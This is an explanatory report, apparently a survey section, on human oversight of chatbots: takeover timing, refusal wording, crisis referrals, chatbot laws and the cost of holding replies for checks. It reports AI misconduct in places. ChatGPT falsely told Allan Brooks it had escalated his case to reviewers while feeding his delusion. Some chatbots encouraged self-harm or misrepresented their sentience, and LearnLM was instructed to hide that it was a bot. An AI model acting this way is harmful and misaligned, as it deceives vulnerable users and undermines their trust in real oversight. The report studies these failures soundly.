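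Because workers were randomly assigned to have the AI or not, comparing the two groups shows the effect of the whole arrangement. To allow for lasting differences between workers, the researchers compared how each group's results changed from the first two weeks to the experiment. In the kinds of chat that the AI could attempt, the average customer rating fell by 0.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, and chats were about 15% shorter. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days didn't change significantly in the analysis by day, but it rose significantly, by 2.5 percentage points, in a second analysis by hour.

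### The results for each kind of takeover

People did not take over chats at random, so Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats that the AI had started with a similar chat that a worker without the AI had handled from the beginning. They matched on features such as the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded.

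The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Reason for takeover | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problem | 4,879 | +21%* | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Customer's emotion | 954 | +50%* | +6.0 points* | −0.928* |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | +10%* | −3.2 points | −0.524* |
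| No takeover | 3,874 | −48%* | −0.6 points | −0.858* |

The durations given here differ from the published percentages because the researchers analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages. That is accurate only for small changes. A coefficient of b multiplies the duration by eᵇ. For chats without a takeover, b is −0.646 and eᵇ is 0.52, so these chats were 48% shorter rather than the published 64.6%.

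After a technical takeover, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them from the start, though they spent longer in the chat. After an emotional takeover, they were much less satisfied and more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial because a worker who steps in early can still rescue the conversation, but by the time the algorithm detects frustration, the customer is too annoyed and the worker makes less effort.

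### Does early takeover explain the difference?

Emotional takeovers came later in the chat than technical ones. Workers wrote about five rounds of messages after every kind of takeover, but those rounds made up 65% of the whole chat when the takeover was technical and 43% when it was emotional. This implies that the AI had handled roughly three rounds before a typical technical takeover and nearly seven before an emotional one.

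However, the comparison makes emotional takeovers look worse than they were. Suppose the AI and human workers upset the same 10% of customers, and upset customers give a rating of 2 while everyone else gives 4. The average rating for a chat with a worker is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. If researchers match the upset customers from the AI chats with ordinary human chats, they will find a drop of 1.8 points, although neither the AI nor the takeover did any harm. Matching on the first message helps only if researchers can tell from it who will become upset later, and many customers start out polite.

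Ratings in the chats without a takeover fell by 0.858, almost as much as after emotional takeovers. They fell even though the same selection should make these chats look better than they were, because most of the upset customers and difficult problems went into the other groups. Timing can't explain the fall, because nobody took over. Repeat contacts didn't increase, so the AI seems to have solved these problems about as often as people did. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated.

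These chats were also much more common than emotional takeovers. Weighting each change in rating by its share of the chats gives

0.441 × (−0.007) + 0.086 × (−0.928) + 0.123 × (−0.524) + 0.350 × (−0.858) = −0.45

which is close to the drop of 0.41 in the randomised comparison. Chats without a takeover account for 0.30 of the 0.45, or about two-thirds, and emotional takeovers for 0.08, or less than a fifth. Even if earlier intervention had completely repaired the emotional cases, most of the loss in ratings would have remained.

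The best evidence for stepping in early comes from takeovers that workers initiated themselves, which happened after about four rounds. Relative to their matches, repeat contacts were 9 percentage points lower than for emotional takeovers, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence from ratings is less clear. Ratings fell by 0.40 points less than after emotional takeovers, but the published standard errors give this difference a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to +0.9. Workers may also have chosen chats they expected to fix.

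Ratings held steady after technical takeovers but fell by half a point after those that workers chose, although both kinds happened early. Something besides timing must therefore explain the difference, probably the customer's mood or the kind of problem. Wang and colleagues read some of the chats that workers had chosen to take over and found both technical and emotional problems in them.

The evidence that workers gave up on upset customers is also fairly weak. After an emotional takeover, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and took about one second longer to reply. A language model rated 44% of workers as proactive after emotional takeovers and 57% after technical ones, but empathy scores were practically the same. The researchers suggest that workers saw the emotional chats as lost causes, but pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid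 workers by the number of these chats they handled, while its quality bonus applied to chats that the AI couldn't attempt, so workers had little financial reason to spend a long time calming one customer.

Early takeover is still a sensible idea, especially since a worker who waits for clear signs of anger steps in too late to prevent it. To test it, the company could randomly vary how sensitive the emotion alarm is, so that some chats go to a worker at the first mild complaint and others only after a stronger one. Customers in the two groups would be alike on average. The company could also see how many unnecessary takeovers the more sensitive alarm causes.

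### What has changed since 2024

The AI in the experiment is now more than two years old. It couldn't handle the customer's problem in 44% of the matched chats, even though Alibaba had selected standard problems. A current model could probably handle more kinds of problem and would need fewer technical takeovers, so the proportions in the experiment are of little use for predicting those in a service today. The fall in ratings without a takeover may be smaller now if stiff or repetitive writing caused it. Customers have also had more practice with chatbots since then, which could make them either more tolerant or quicker to ask for a person.

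The difficulty of calming an angry customer is less likely to depend on the model's age. But if better models solve most ordinary problems, workers will see a larger share of difficult and emotional cases, the kind with the worst results in the experiment. The experiment ran for only 17 days with the AI, and Alibaba gave the system to all workers on 1 September, so the results can't show how people cope with such work over months.

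### What supervision does to the supervisor's other work

Supervising the AI seems to have helped workers with their other chats. For chats that the AI couldn't attempt, ratings rose by 0.09 points in the group with the AI. Those workers switched away from each of these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less on something else. They still had the same number of chats open at once, but some needed less of their attention.

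The improvement was small but affected 94% of chats, while the drop of 0.41 points affected 6%. Multiplying each change by its share of chats gives +0.086 and −0.024. Across all chats, the average rating rose by 0.055, which wasn't statistically significant. Customers who got the AI were clearly less satisfied, but a company that looked only at this average would conclude that the AI did no harm.

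Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise. These workers might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had already frustrated, and they could lose touch with ordinary problems. The other workers would lose the benefit of the lighter workload. The Eedi tutors had a more positive experience, at least over seven weeks. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and three of the five interviewed had learned new ways of teaching from the drafts. A small group worried about their jobs.

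### How common is human oversight?

Mental-health chatbots are an obvious place for human oversight, but the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues names only seven, out of 21, that had some form of it:

- Staff supervised all of Therabot's replies, though after participants had received them.
- Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor in real time during a single session.
- Therapists watched ExpandXR, which uses AI characters in therapy for traumatised first responders, and could stop a scene.
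- Clinicians monitored conversations with Limbic Care, which supports group therapy in the NHS.
- Human moderators reviewed flagged material from Clare R and Emohaa.
- The research team for ComPeer stayed in contact with participants, a lighter form of oversight.

That is a third of the chatbots, and the arrangements differ greatly. A therapist in the room can stop the session at once, but a moderator who reads a flagged message hours later can't prevent the reply. The proportion may also be different outside research. The review includes few commercial products, and some studies may not have reported the oversight they had. On the other hand, researchers can supervise a few dozen trial participants in ways that a company can't supervise a million app users.

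At the Eedi simulation's rate of 330 messages an hour, approving a million replies would take about 3,000 hours. The checker in the earlier example flags about 5,095 of every million turns, which people could read in about 15 hours at the same rate. Both figures are optimistic, because judging a possible suicide risk takes longer than approving a message about fractions. Olisaeloka and colleagues also doubt that companies could review every exchange, and suggest that classifiers select conversations for people to read. Reviewers would then miss any dangerous messages that the classifier missed.

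### Do users know that a person is reading?

When pupils agreed to take part in the Eedi trial, they learned that their tutors might use AI, but during a session the screen looked the same whether a tutor or LearnLM was writing. LearnLM used a human first name and had instructions not to let pupils know that it was a bot. The sample responses for rude pupils included a reminder that they were "speaking to a real person". This was partly true, since a tutor read every message and took responsibility for it, but a pupil could easily have believed that the tutor had also written it.

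Wang and colleagues don't say whether Taobao's customers knew they were talking to an AI or noticed when a worker took over. In the sample chat, the worker starts without an introduction and calls the customer "Dear", as the AI did. One sign that could trigger an emotional takeover was a customer doubting who was answering, so some customers evidently had such doubts. If a customer thinks one person has been giving useless answers for seven rounds, an unannounced takeover gives them no reason to expect a better answer in the eighth.

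Users of a mental-health chatbot may make the opposite mistake and think that only a machine is reading. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts more freely than they would tell a person. A notice that staff read the conversations could therefore make some users withhold the suicidal thoughts that staff are looking for. Without the notice, users may reveal things to a stranger that they meant to keep from other people. Neither trial varied what users were told, so neither could measure these effects. A study could do so by telling a randomly chosen group of users that a person may read the chat and comparing what they disclose with what other users disclose, as long as everyone had agreed to the monitoring beforehand.

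## What should an intervention say, especially to a user in distress?

An intervention can replace a chatbot's reply with text from the model or the company, such as a bare refusal, an explanation, a helpline number or a suggestion to take a break. Researchers have tested the wording of refusals on ordinary users, but they know much less about what to say to someone who is desperate or losing touch with reality.

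### Five ways to answer a risky question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of refusal with a full answer. The table gives an invented example of each, replying to the paracetamol question as if a checker had flagged it because of the cold remedy.

| Strategy | What the reply does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't answer that." |
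| Explanation | Declines and gives the reason | "I can't give you a dose, because your cold remedy may already contain paracetamol." |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | "I can't give you a dose, but I can help you read the label on your cold remedy." |
| Partial compliance | Stays general, without saying that it is leaving anything out | "Paracetamol is a common treatment for headaches. The right amount depends on several things." |
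| Full compliance | Answers the question | The dose, with a warning about the cold remedy |

The researchers recruited 480 adults in the United States, who each rated eight replies, giving 3,840 ratings in total. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and each participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind. The requests sounded harmless, and participants had to imagine a motive for each one. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might be collecting them for a coffee-table book or might want to offend people with them.

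Participants liked full answers best and direct refusals least. Partial compliance was the most acceptable type of refusal. Compared with a full answer, it lowered ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections ranked between partial compliance and direct refusals, and explanations rated slightly higher than redirections, especially for transparency.

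Participants' ratings depended most on whether the reply matched their expectations, and the motive they imagined made little difference. Those who imagined a harmful motive also preferred full answers, so a company can't choose its wording by popularity alone.

Partial compliance can mislead users, a drawback that this experiment couldn't reveal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and they acknowledge that it creates an illusion of compliance. As with Fable 5's hidden limits, users don't learn that the chatbot is holding something back. The paracetamol user might mistake the vague reply for the whole answer and follow the dose on the packet. A chatbot could give the same general information and say openly what it was leaving out, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

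Participants also judged each reply alone and couldn't ask a follow-up question. In a real conversation, the user would probably respond to the vague answer with "So how many tablets?", and a second vague answer would seem evasive. A refusal may also shock the user more after ten helpful replies than at the start, given how much expectations mattered in the experiment. The user may not know whether their last message or an earlier one caused it. But a model that has the conversation history can give a more specific explanation, such as naming the cold remedy.

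### How current models refuse

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed how 16 models turn down harmful requests. They sent each model the same 200 requests, covering 14 kinds of harm, and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. The models declined 77% of the requests and complied fully or partly with 21%. For the other 2%, a safety filter returned only an error.

The model gave an ethical reason, such as the harm the request could cause, in 70% of the refusals. It gave no reason in 23%, cited its rules in 6% and said it wasn't able to do what was asked in 1%. The share of refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. The model provided a safer alternative in 39% of the refusals, and offered other help or a change of subject in 55%.

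A refusal that gives an ethical reason, such as "That would be harmful", implies that the user wanted to do harm, whereas "I can't help with this here" puts the responsibility on the company. The difference matters a lot after a false alarm. In the earlier example of a rare danger, a checker flagged more than fifty harmless turns for each harmful one, so an accusing notice would mostly insult innocent people. However, Li and colleagues used only harmful requests, and models may refuse more gently when a request is ambiguous.

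Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most caring, but about 40% of them still presented the request or the intention behind it as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed, and that British clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. A model can decline to give dangerous information just as firmly without judging the person or calling the request harmful. It could say, "I won't help with that, but I'm glad you told me. Are you safe right now?"

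Expressions of concern can also come across as accusations. When one user asked how to injure someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional in case the user was having thoughts of harming others. A novelist asking the same question might be offended. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to any of these styles, but they cite research on mental health support in which people experienced refusal as part of a relationship rather than as a single event. This is another reason to be careful about applying ratings of single replies to long conversations.

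### Do helpline messages work?

A chatbot's software can direct someone in distress to a helpline by displaying a banner beside the conversation, sending a prepared message instead of the model's reply, or instructing the model to mention the helpline in its own words. A banner reliably shows the right number, but the model has no record of it unless the software also adds it to the conversation history. Without that record, if the user writes "I already tried them and nobody answered", the model may misinterpret "them". A reply in the model's own words can respond to what the person said, but it needs checking like any other reply.

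*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged their painful feelings in 66.2% of cases, and discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about other people, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

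Many participants went through repeated crises while using the chatbot, which Moore and colleagues take as a sign that giving people helpline numbers may not be effective. This evidence is weak because the study included only people who reported harm, so someone who called a helpline after the first message and recovered would be unlikely to appear in it. The chatbots also failed to discourage self-harm or mention outside help in more than four out of ten cases, so some of the later crises may have followed earlier ones in which the chatbot made no referral.

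A company could test different messages by randomly varying whether they give a phone number, offer to connect the user with one tap, or first ask what has happened, and then counting how many people contact a service. With consent, it could also ask them a week later how they are. Comparing reasonable versions of the referral would be ethical as long as every user received one.

Moore and colleagues suggest having crisis responders review flagged conversations and join the chat. The person would then get help without having to make a phone call, which can be hard for someone in crisis. But it would take a great many responders. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* gives OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, at a time when it had 800 million of them. That is

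0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

At 20 minutes each, these conversations would take about 187,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of about 4,700 people. This doesn't include users with suicidal thoughts but no signs of psychosis or mania, or the time lost to false alarms. A company would probably have to reserve responders for the most urgent cases. The responders would also need to step in early, since the Taobao experiment suggests that a late takeover does little for someone already upset.

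### What the Woebot trial can show

Woebot was a mental-health chatbot that followed written rules and guided users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In late 2023 its developer tested a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. For two weeks, 81 adults used this version and 79 used a rule-based one (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

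In the new version, every message from a user went through checks before the language model received it:

1. One classifier looked for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent attempt. If it found one, the message never reached the language model, and the user got the option of viewing a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for messages that were off the subject, including gibberish and attempts to change the model's instructions, and the software steered the user back to the exercise.
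3. The remaining messages went to the model together with rules, such as not to diagnose or give medical advice.
4. A content filter from Microsoft's Azure service screened both the input and the output, and the software then checked the output's format and looked for banned words.

The user saw a reply only after it had passed, so these were held replies.

Satisfaction was almost the same in both groups, at 23.5 for the new version and 24.0 for the old one on a scale from 8 to 32. The two groups also reported equally strong bonds with the chatbot at the end. The new version was better at understanding people's problems, and users confirmed its summary 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the old one.

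The trial was too small to detect modest differences. Given how much individual scores varied, the half-point gap in satisfaction has a 95% interval of roughly −2.5 to +1.5 points. A large drop in satisfaction is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

Staff later reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the predefined rules. The true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 700, or higher if the replies weren't independent of each other. The rules were also narrow. When a participant said only that they were hungover, Woebot replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The review didn't count this as a failure. It contains no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language, but it would be a poor reply to someone with a drinking problem.

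The new version added both a language model and a set of checks for it, and no group used the model without the checks, so the results can't show how the checks affected users. If the checks annoyed people and the better replies pleased them, the two effects could have cancelled out. The trial can't show the effect of the helpline message either, because the classifier for dangerous intentions ran in both groups. It also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intention to do so, although the message is mainly for them.

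Even so, 25% of participants in one group and 17% in the other had at least one detection during the two weeks. Campellone and colleagues don't say how many detections were false alarms or whether anyone opened the list of helplines. They propose a "dismantling study", in which researchers would remove or change one safeguard at a time and measure the effect. To test the helpline message, researchers could keep the classifier and vary only what appears after an alarm.

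### What California and New York require

California and New York are among the American states with laws on what certain chatbots must tell users during a conversation. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's is part of a budget bill, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025), and its notice rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025).

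| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that simulate a human relationship, remember the user and ask unprompted questions about emotions |
| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | For all users, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
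| Reminder to take a break | For known minors, at least every three hours | Not required |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California also requires companies to have a procedure that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish details of it. Both laws exclude chatbots that only do customer service. New York also excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law doesn't apply, even if some people use it as a friend. California excludes a chatbot only if it is used only for such purposes, which makes that argument harder.

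Neither law prescribes the wording of the crisis referral or requires companies to find out whether it helped. From July 2027, companies in California must report each year how many referrals they made, and the state will publish the data. These counts won't show how many people contacted a helpline, and a rising count could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has more users or that its checker has become more sensitive.

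Both states added stricter rules for children in 2026. California's new laws, from September, require developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the package also limits chatbot sessions.

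A New York law signed on 28 October bans 12 kinds of behaviour by companion chatbots towards users under 18, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which doesn't require government identification. Penalties for breaking the law can include shutting down the chatbot.

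Under the older notice rule, a chatbot could show the required notice and claim to have feelings five minutes later without breaking the rule. To comply with the ban, a company has to control what the model writes to children throughout the conversation.

### Can a reminder that the chatbot isn't human do harm?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues for these reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He says that people can know they are talking to a machine and still respond to it as if it were a person, and that a reminder interrupts the process by which some users develop feelings for the chatbot.

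The argument against the notice is that it may hurt people who have nobody else to talk to. Most of them know that the chatbot is a program, so the notice gives them no new information. But it does remind them that nobody is there, possibly just after they have confided something painful. They might feel lonelier, or stop confiding in the chatbot without finding a person to confide in instead.

Supporters of the reminders can reply that an isolated person has the most to lose from mistaking a chatbot for a friend. Some people do seem to make this mistake. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, all 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. The chatbots contributed to the confusion, since they were 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent their sentience in the few messages after a user treated them as a person. These participants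 had all reported harm, so they don't represent lonely users in general, but they are the kind of user the laws are meant to protect.

Both sides could be right about different people. A reminder might loosen an unhealthy attachment for one user and make another feel rejected, and an average over all users would hide both effects. Someone who uses the chatbot less after a reminder may have phoned a friend or given up on talking to anyone, so an experiment would have to measure loneliness and contact with other people as well as time spent with the chatbot.

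The wording could reduce the risk. New York requires only a clear statement that the user isn't communicating with a human, and a company can add to it. "You are not talking to a human" is correct but cold. "I'm an AI, so I can't come over or ring you tomorrow. Is there someone who could?" gives the same fact and encourages the user to turn to other people. But it may irritate a user who has nobody to turn to, so it would also need testing.

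The law requires a notice at least every three hours, so companies can also choose to show it early. If a user calmly changes the subject after two and a half hours, the software can show the notice then, so that it is less likely to interrupt a conversation about suicide at the three-hour mark.

### A million words and no intervention

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT encouraged him for about three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words and 300 hours. It told him the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn government agencies about security flaws.

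Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks, on realising that ChatGPT had misled him, asked it to report itself. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and later told him that several critical flags had gone to human reviewers. Both claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a review and couldn't see whether an automatic system had flagged anything.

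Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team and described serious psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He asked for his case to go to the safety or legal team, and support sent him general advice about chatbots' mistakes. He wrote a third time with more evidence, and again nobody addressed the details.

Adler also writes that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler ran the tools himself on the finished transcripts, as Landymore explains in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, so the flags don't mean that OpenAI was alerted during the conversation. The tools are classifiers that OpenAI developed in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering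 agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

These results show that OpenAI had the technical means to detect the pattern, but not that it was running these classifiers on live conversations or that an employee saw a warning and ignored it. Landymore notes that OpenAI hadn't said it was using them. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

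The percentages also need a comparison. An 85% rate of unwavering agreement would be much less striking if the classifiers found it in 60% of ordinary conversations than if they found it in 5%. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which appears to report the research with MIT, notes that its classifiers sometimes make mistakes. The paper uses them to describe patterns across many conversations, not to describe single ones precisely. A high rate over thousands of messages is stronger evidence than one flag, but a classifier that misreads Brooks's way of writing could make the same mistake thousands of times.

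Even an accurate flag wouldn't have helped Brooks by itself. OpenAI would also have needed a rule for when to act on flags, and then a message, a different model or a person to break the pattern. In this case, the only sign of an intervention was a false one from the chatbot. A user who believes a safety team is reviewing the conversation has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Adler therefore recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of what it can do and testing whether it describes its abilities honestly. By the same logic, a notice should promise human review only if a person will read the conversation.

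OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. Its measures included referring users to professional help and encouraging them to take breaks during long sessions.

### Breaks, fresh starts and endings

New York requires companion chatbots to show a notice every three hours. In 300 hours of continuous use, Brooks would have seen about 100 short notices, or one for every 10,000 words of a conversation in which the chatbot kept telling him how important he was. If he had talked in two-hour sessions, he might have seen only the daily notice. Neither state's law defines how long a pause must be to start a new session. The timer also doesn't depend on what the user says, so a person can go through a severe crisis in 20 minutes without triggering it.

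A break can give someone time to sleep or talk to a friend, but when they return, the model receives the same conversation history, including its own earlier agreement, and will probably continue in the same direction. Starting a new chat removes that history, unless the chatbot has saved some of it in its memory. Adler suggests gently nudging users towards a new chat, partly for this reason and partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

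Brooks's recovery fits this explanation. He broke free of the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the earlier conversation. But we can't tell from one case whether he recovered because the new conversation had a clean history, because the model was different, or because he already had enough doubt to ask for a second opinion.

A message that suggests starting a new chat should give the user a reason, for example: "This chat has become very long, and I may be repeating my own mistakes. Try describing your idea in a new chat, or to someone you trust." A message like "Time for a break?" is easier to dismiss, and a user who believes the world depends on their work is likely to ignore it.

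Ending the conversation is the strongest option. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its apps as a last resort, mainly when users were persistently abusive. The user could no longer write in that chat but could immediately start another or edit an earlier message. Anthropic instructed the models not to end a chat if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

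That exception makes sense, because ending the chat would take away the one place where the person is asking for help. But someone with a delusion can be in danger without mentioning self-harm, and continuing the conversation may increase the danger. The software could then close the old chat and open a new one where the user can keep talking, starting with a short message that explains the change and gives a way to reach a human.

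## When is it better to delay a reply, stop it or correct it later?

Holding replies for a check makes every user wait, including the great majority whose reply was fine. A follow-up correction interrupts only the users who got a bad reply, but some of them will already have acted on it. The better choice depends on how common bad replies are, how quickly people act on them and how much harm follows. The calculation below illustrates this trade-off with invented numbers.

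### A simple cost comparison

Count every cost in minutes of the user's time, and let

- w be the cost of waiting for a check on every turn
- p be the chance that a reply is bad
- a be the chance that the user acts on a bad reply before the correction arrives
- h be the harm if they do
- r be the disruption a correction causes, because the user has to read it, work out what it refers to and return to what they were doing.

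Holding costs w for every reply. Correcting later costs nothing when the reply is good and an average of ah + r when it is bad. If the checker catches every bad reply and false alarms cost the same either way, holding is better when

w < p(ah + r)

Suppose p is 1%, a is 0.3 and r is 2. For a medicine dose, h might be 100, because most people who take too many tablets recover but a few need hospital treatment. The threshold is then 0.01 × (0.3 × 100 + 2) = 0.32 minutes, or 19 seconds. For an advertising slogan with a clumsy phrase, h might be 1, and the threshold is 0.01 × (0.3 × 1 + 2) = 0.023 minutes, or 1.4 seconds. Holding the whole paracetamol reply delays its first words by seven seconds, which is worthwhile for the dose, but the same delay would not be worthwhile for the slogan.

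The company could also do nothing. A correction helps only users who haven't acted yet, so it is worth sending only if (1 − a)h is greater than r. Correcting the dose takes two minutes and prevents 70 minutes of harm. The company should not correct the slogan, because that would also take two minutes but prevent only 0.7 minutes of harm.

These results depend heavily on p, the share of replies that are bad. If only one medicine reply in 1,000 is bad, the first threshold falls from 19 seconds to about two, and a seven-second hold is no longer worthwhile. A checker that catches only half of the bad replies halves both thresholds.

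False alarms can also change whether holding a reply is better than correcting it later. If the checker wrongly flags 0.5% of good replies, and blocking a good reply wastes five more minutes of the user's time than a needless correction, holding loses the user an extra 0.025 minutes per reply on average. That alone exceeds the slogan's threshold, even if the check takes no time. But false alarms can favor holding if the software replaces a held reply with an equally good one, because a needless correction makes the user doubt a right answer.

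### Stopping a reply or correcting it at once

Stopping a reply midway lowers *a*, because the user has seen less text and has had less time to act. It may raise *r*, because the user loses the rest of the answer and has to ask again. If *a* falls to 0.05 and *r* rises to 3, the average loss per reply is 0.08 minutes for the dose and 0.03 minutes for the slogan.

| Arrangement | Medicine dose | Slogan |
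|---|---|---|
| Hold every reply for 7 seconds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Stop bad replies partway | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Correct bad replies later | 0.32 | 0.023 |
| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Stopping looks best for the dose, but it doesn't suit an omission like the missing paracetamol warning, which a checker can't confirm until the reply ends. The software could show the reply as the model writes it, check it at the end and put a notice beside the dose at 7.5 seconds. If 2% of users miss the notice and take the tablets, and r is still 2, the expected loss is 0.01 × (0.02 × 100 + 2) = 0.04 minutes, a third of the loss from holding the reply. Holding becomes better only if about 10% or more of users act before they see the notice.

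Both w and a depend on how long the check takes, so they are not independent. If a check takes seconds and the user needs minutes to act, the company can usually show the reply and correct it at once. Holding the reply makes more sense when people can act within seconds, for example by copying and running a command, or when reading the text is itself harmful.

The harm can also grow in different ways over time. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) formally distinguishes harm that rises steadily with delay from harm that stays near zero until a deadline and then jumps. The paracetamol user's risk grows in steps, with each dose. A bad slogan does almost no harm until the user sends it to the printer, and then it may do far more harm than a one-minute delay would. The company therefore can't set h from the subject alone. If the user writes "I'm sending this to the printer now", a checker should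 be more cautious about the slogan.

When a correction arrives later, the company has to decide whether to interrupt the user or leave a notice for them to find. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a rule developed at Microsoft for email alerts. The rule multiplies the harm from each minute's delay by the number of minutes until the user would have seen the message anyway, and recommends an alert only if the result exceeds the harm from interrupting. For example, a chatbot's error might waste half a minute of the user's time for every minute it stands, and an interruption might waste two minutes. If the user would otherwise find the notice after 20 minutes, interrupting saves 10 minutes and is worthwhile. If they would find it after two minutes, interrupting saves only one minute and is not.

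### Using a quick first check

A company doesn't have to treat all replies alike. A quick check can pick out the few replies worth holding, for instance by recognising a question about a dose, which is easier than recognising a wrong answer. Suppose it selects 5% of replies, and these include 90% of the bad ones. The software holds the selected replies for seven seconds and corrects the remaining bad ones later. With the medicine figures, the cost is

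0.05 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 0.038 minutes

or about a third of the cost of holding everything. But the first check must select at least 65% of the bad replies, or holding everything would be cheaper.

*PGuard* reports a test of two such stages. On ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, the first stage flagged 0.215% of replies. A slower model reviewed those and confirmed about a quarter, so the software blocked 0.056% of all replies. On requests designed to defeat safety training, the second stage removed the false alarms about replies, but the published percentages imply that the system caught 19 of 22 unsafe replies with or without the second stage.

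The first check can also sort replies into three groups. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this with two thresholds, and only the uncertain cases between them go to a more expensive model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to that model and raises the cost.

A quick first check wastes time if it clears too few replies to let them skip the slower check. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the break-even point for trying a cheap model before an expensive one, and the same arithmetic applies to checks. If the quick check delays every reply by 0.2 seconds and the slow one takes seven seconds, the quick check must clear at least 0.2/7 of replies, or about 3%, to break even. Most quick checks would clear far more at launch, but the share can fall as users bring different questions, so the company has to keep measuring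 it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some harms can't sensibly be weighed against minutes of waiting. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, the victims are other people, and a user who wanted the instructions will ignore a correction. For such subjects, a company can require that all text be checked before it reaches the user, and use the comparison only to find which arrangement that follows this rule takes the least of users' time. Adding up waiting time across users to compare it with harm is also debatable for more ordinary harms. A seven-second wait for a million users comes to about 1,900 hours, but many people would deny that any number of small annoyances can outweigh one person's liver failure.

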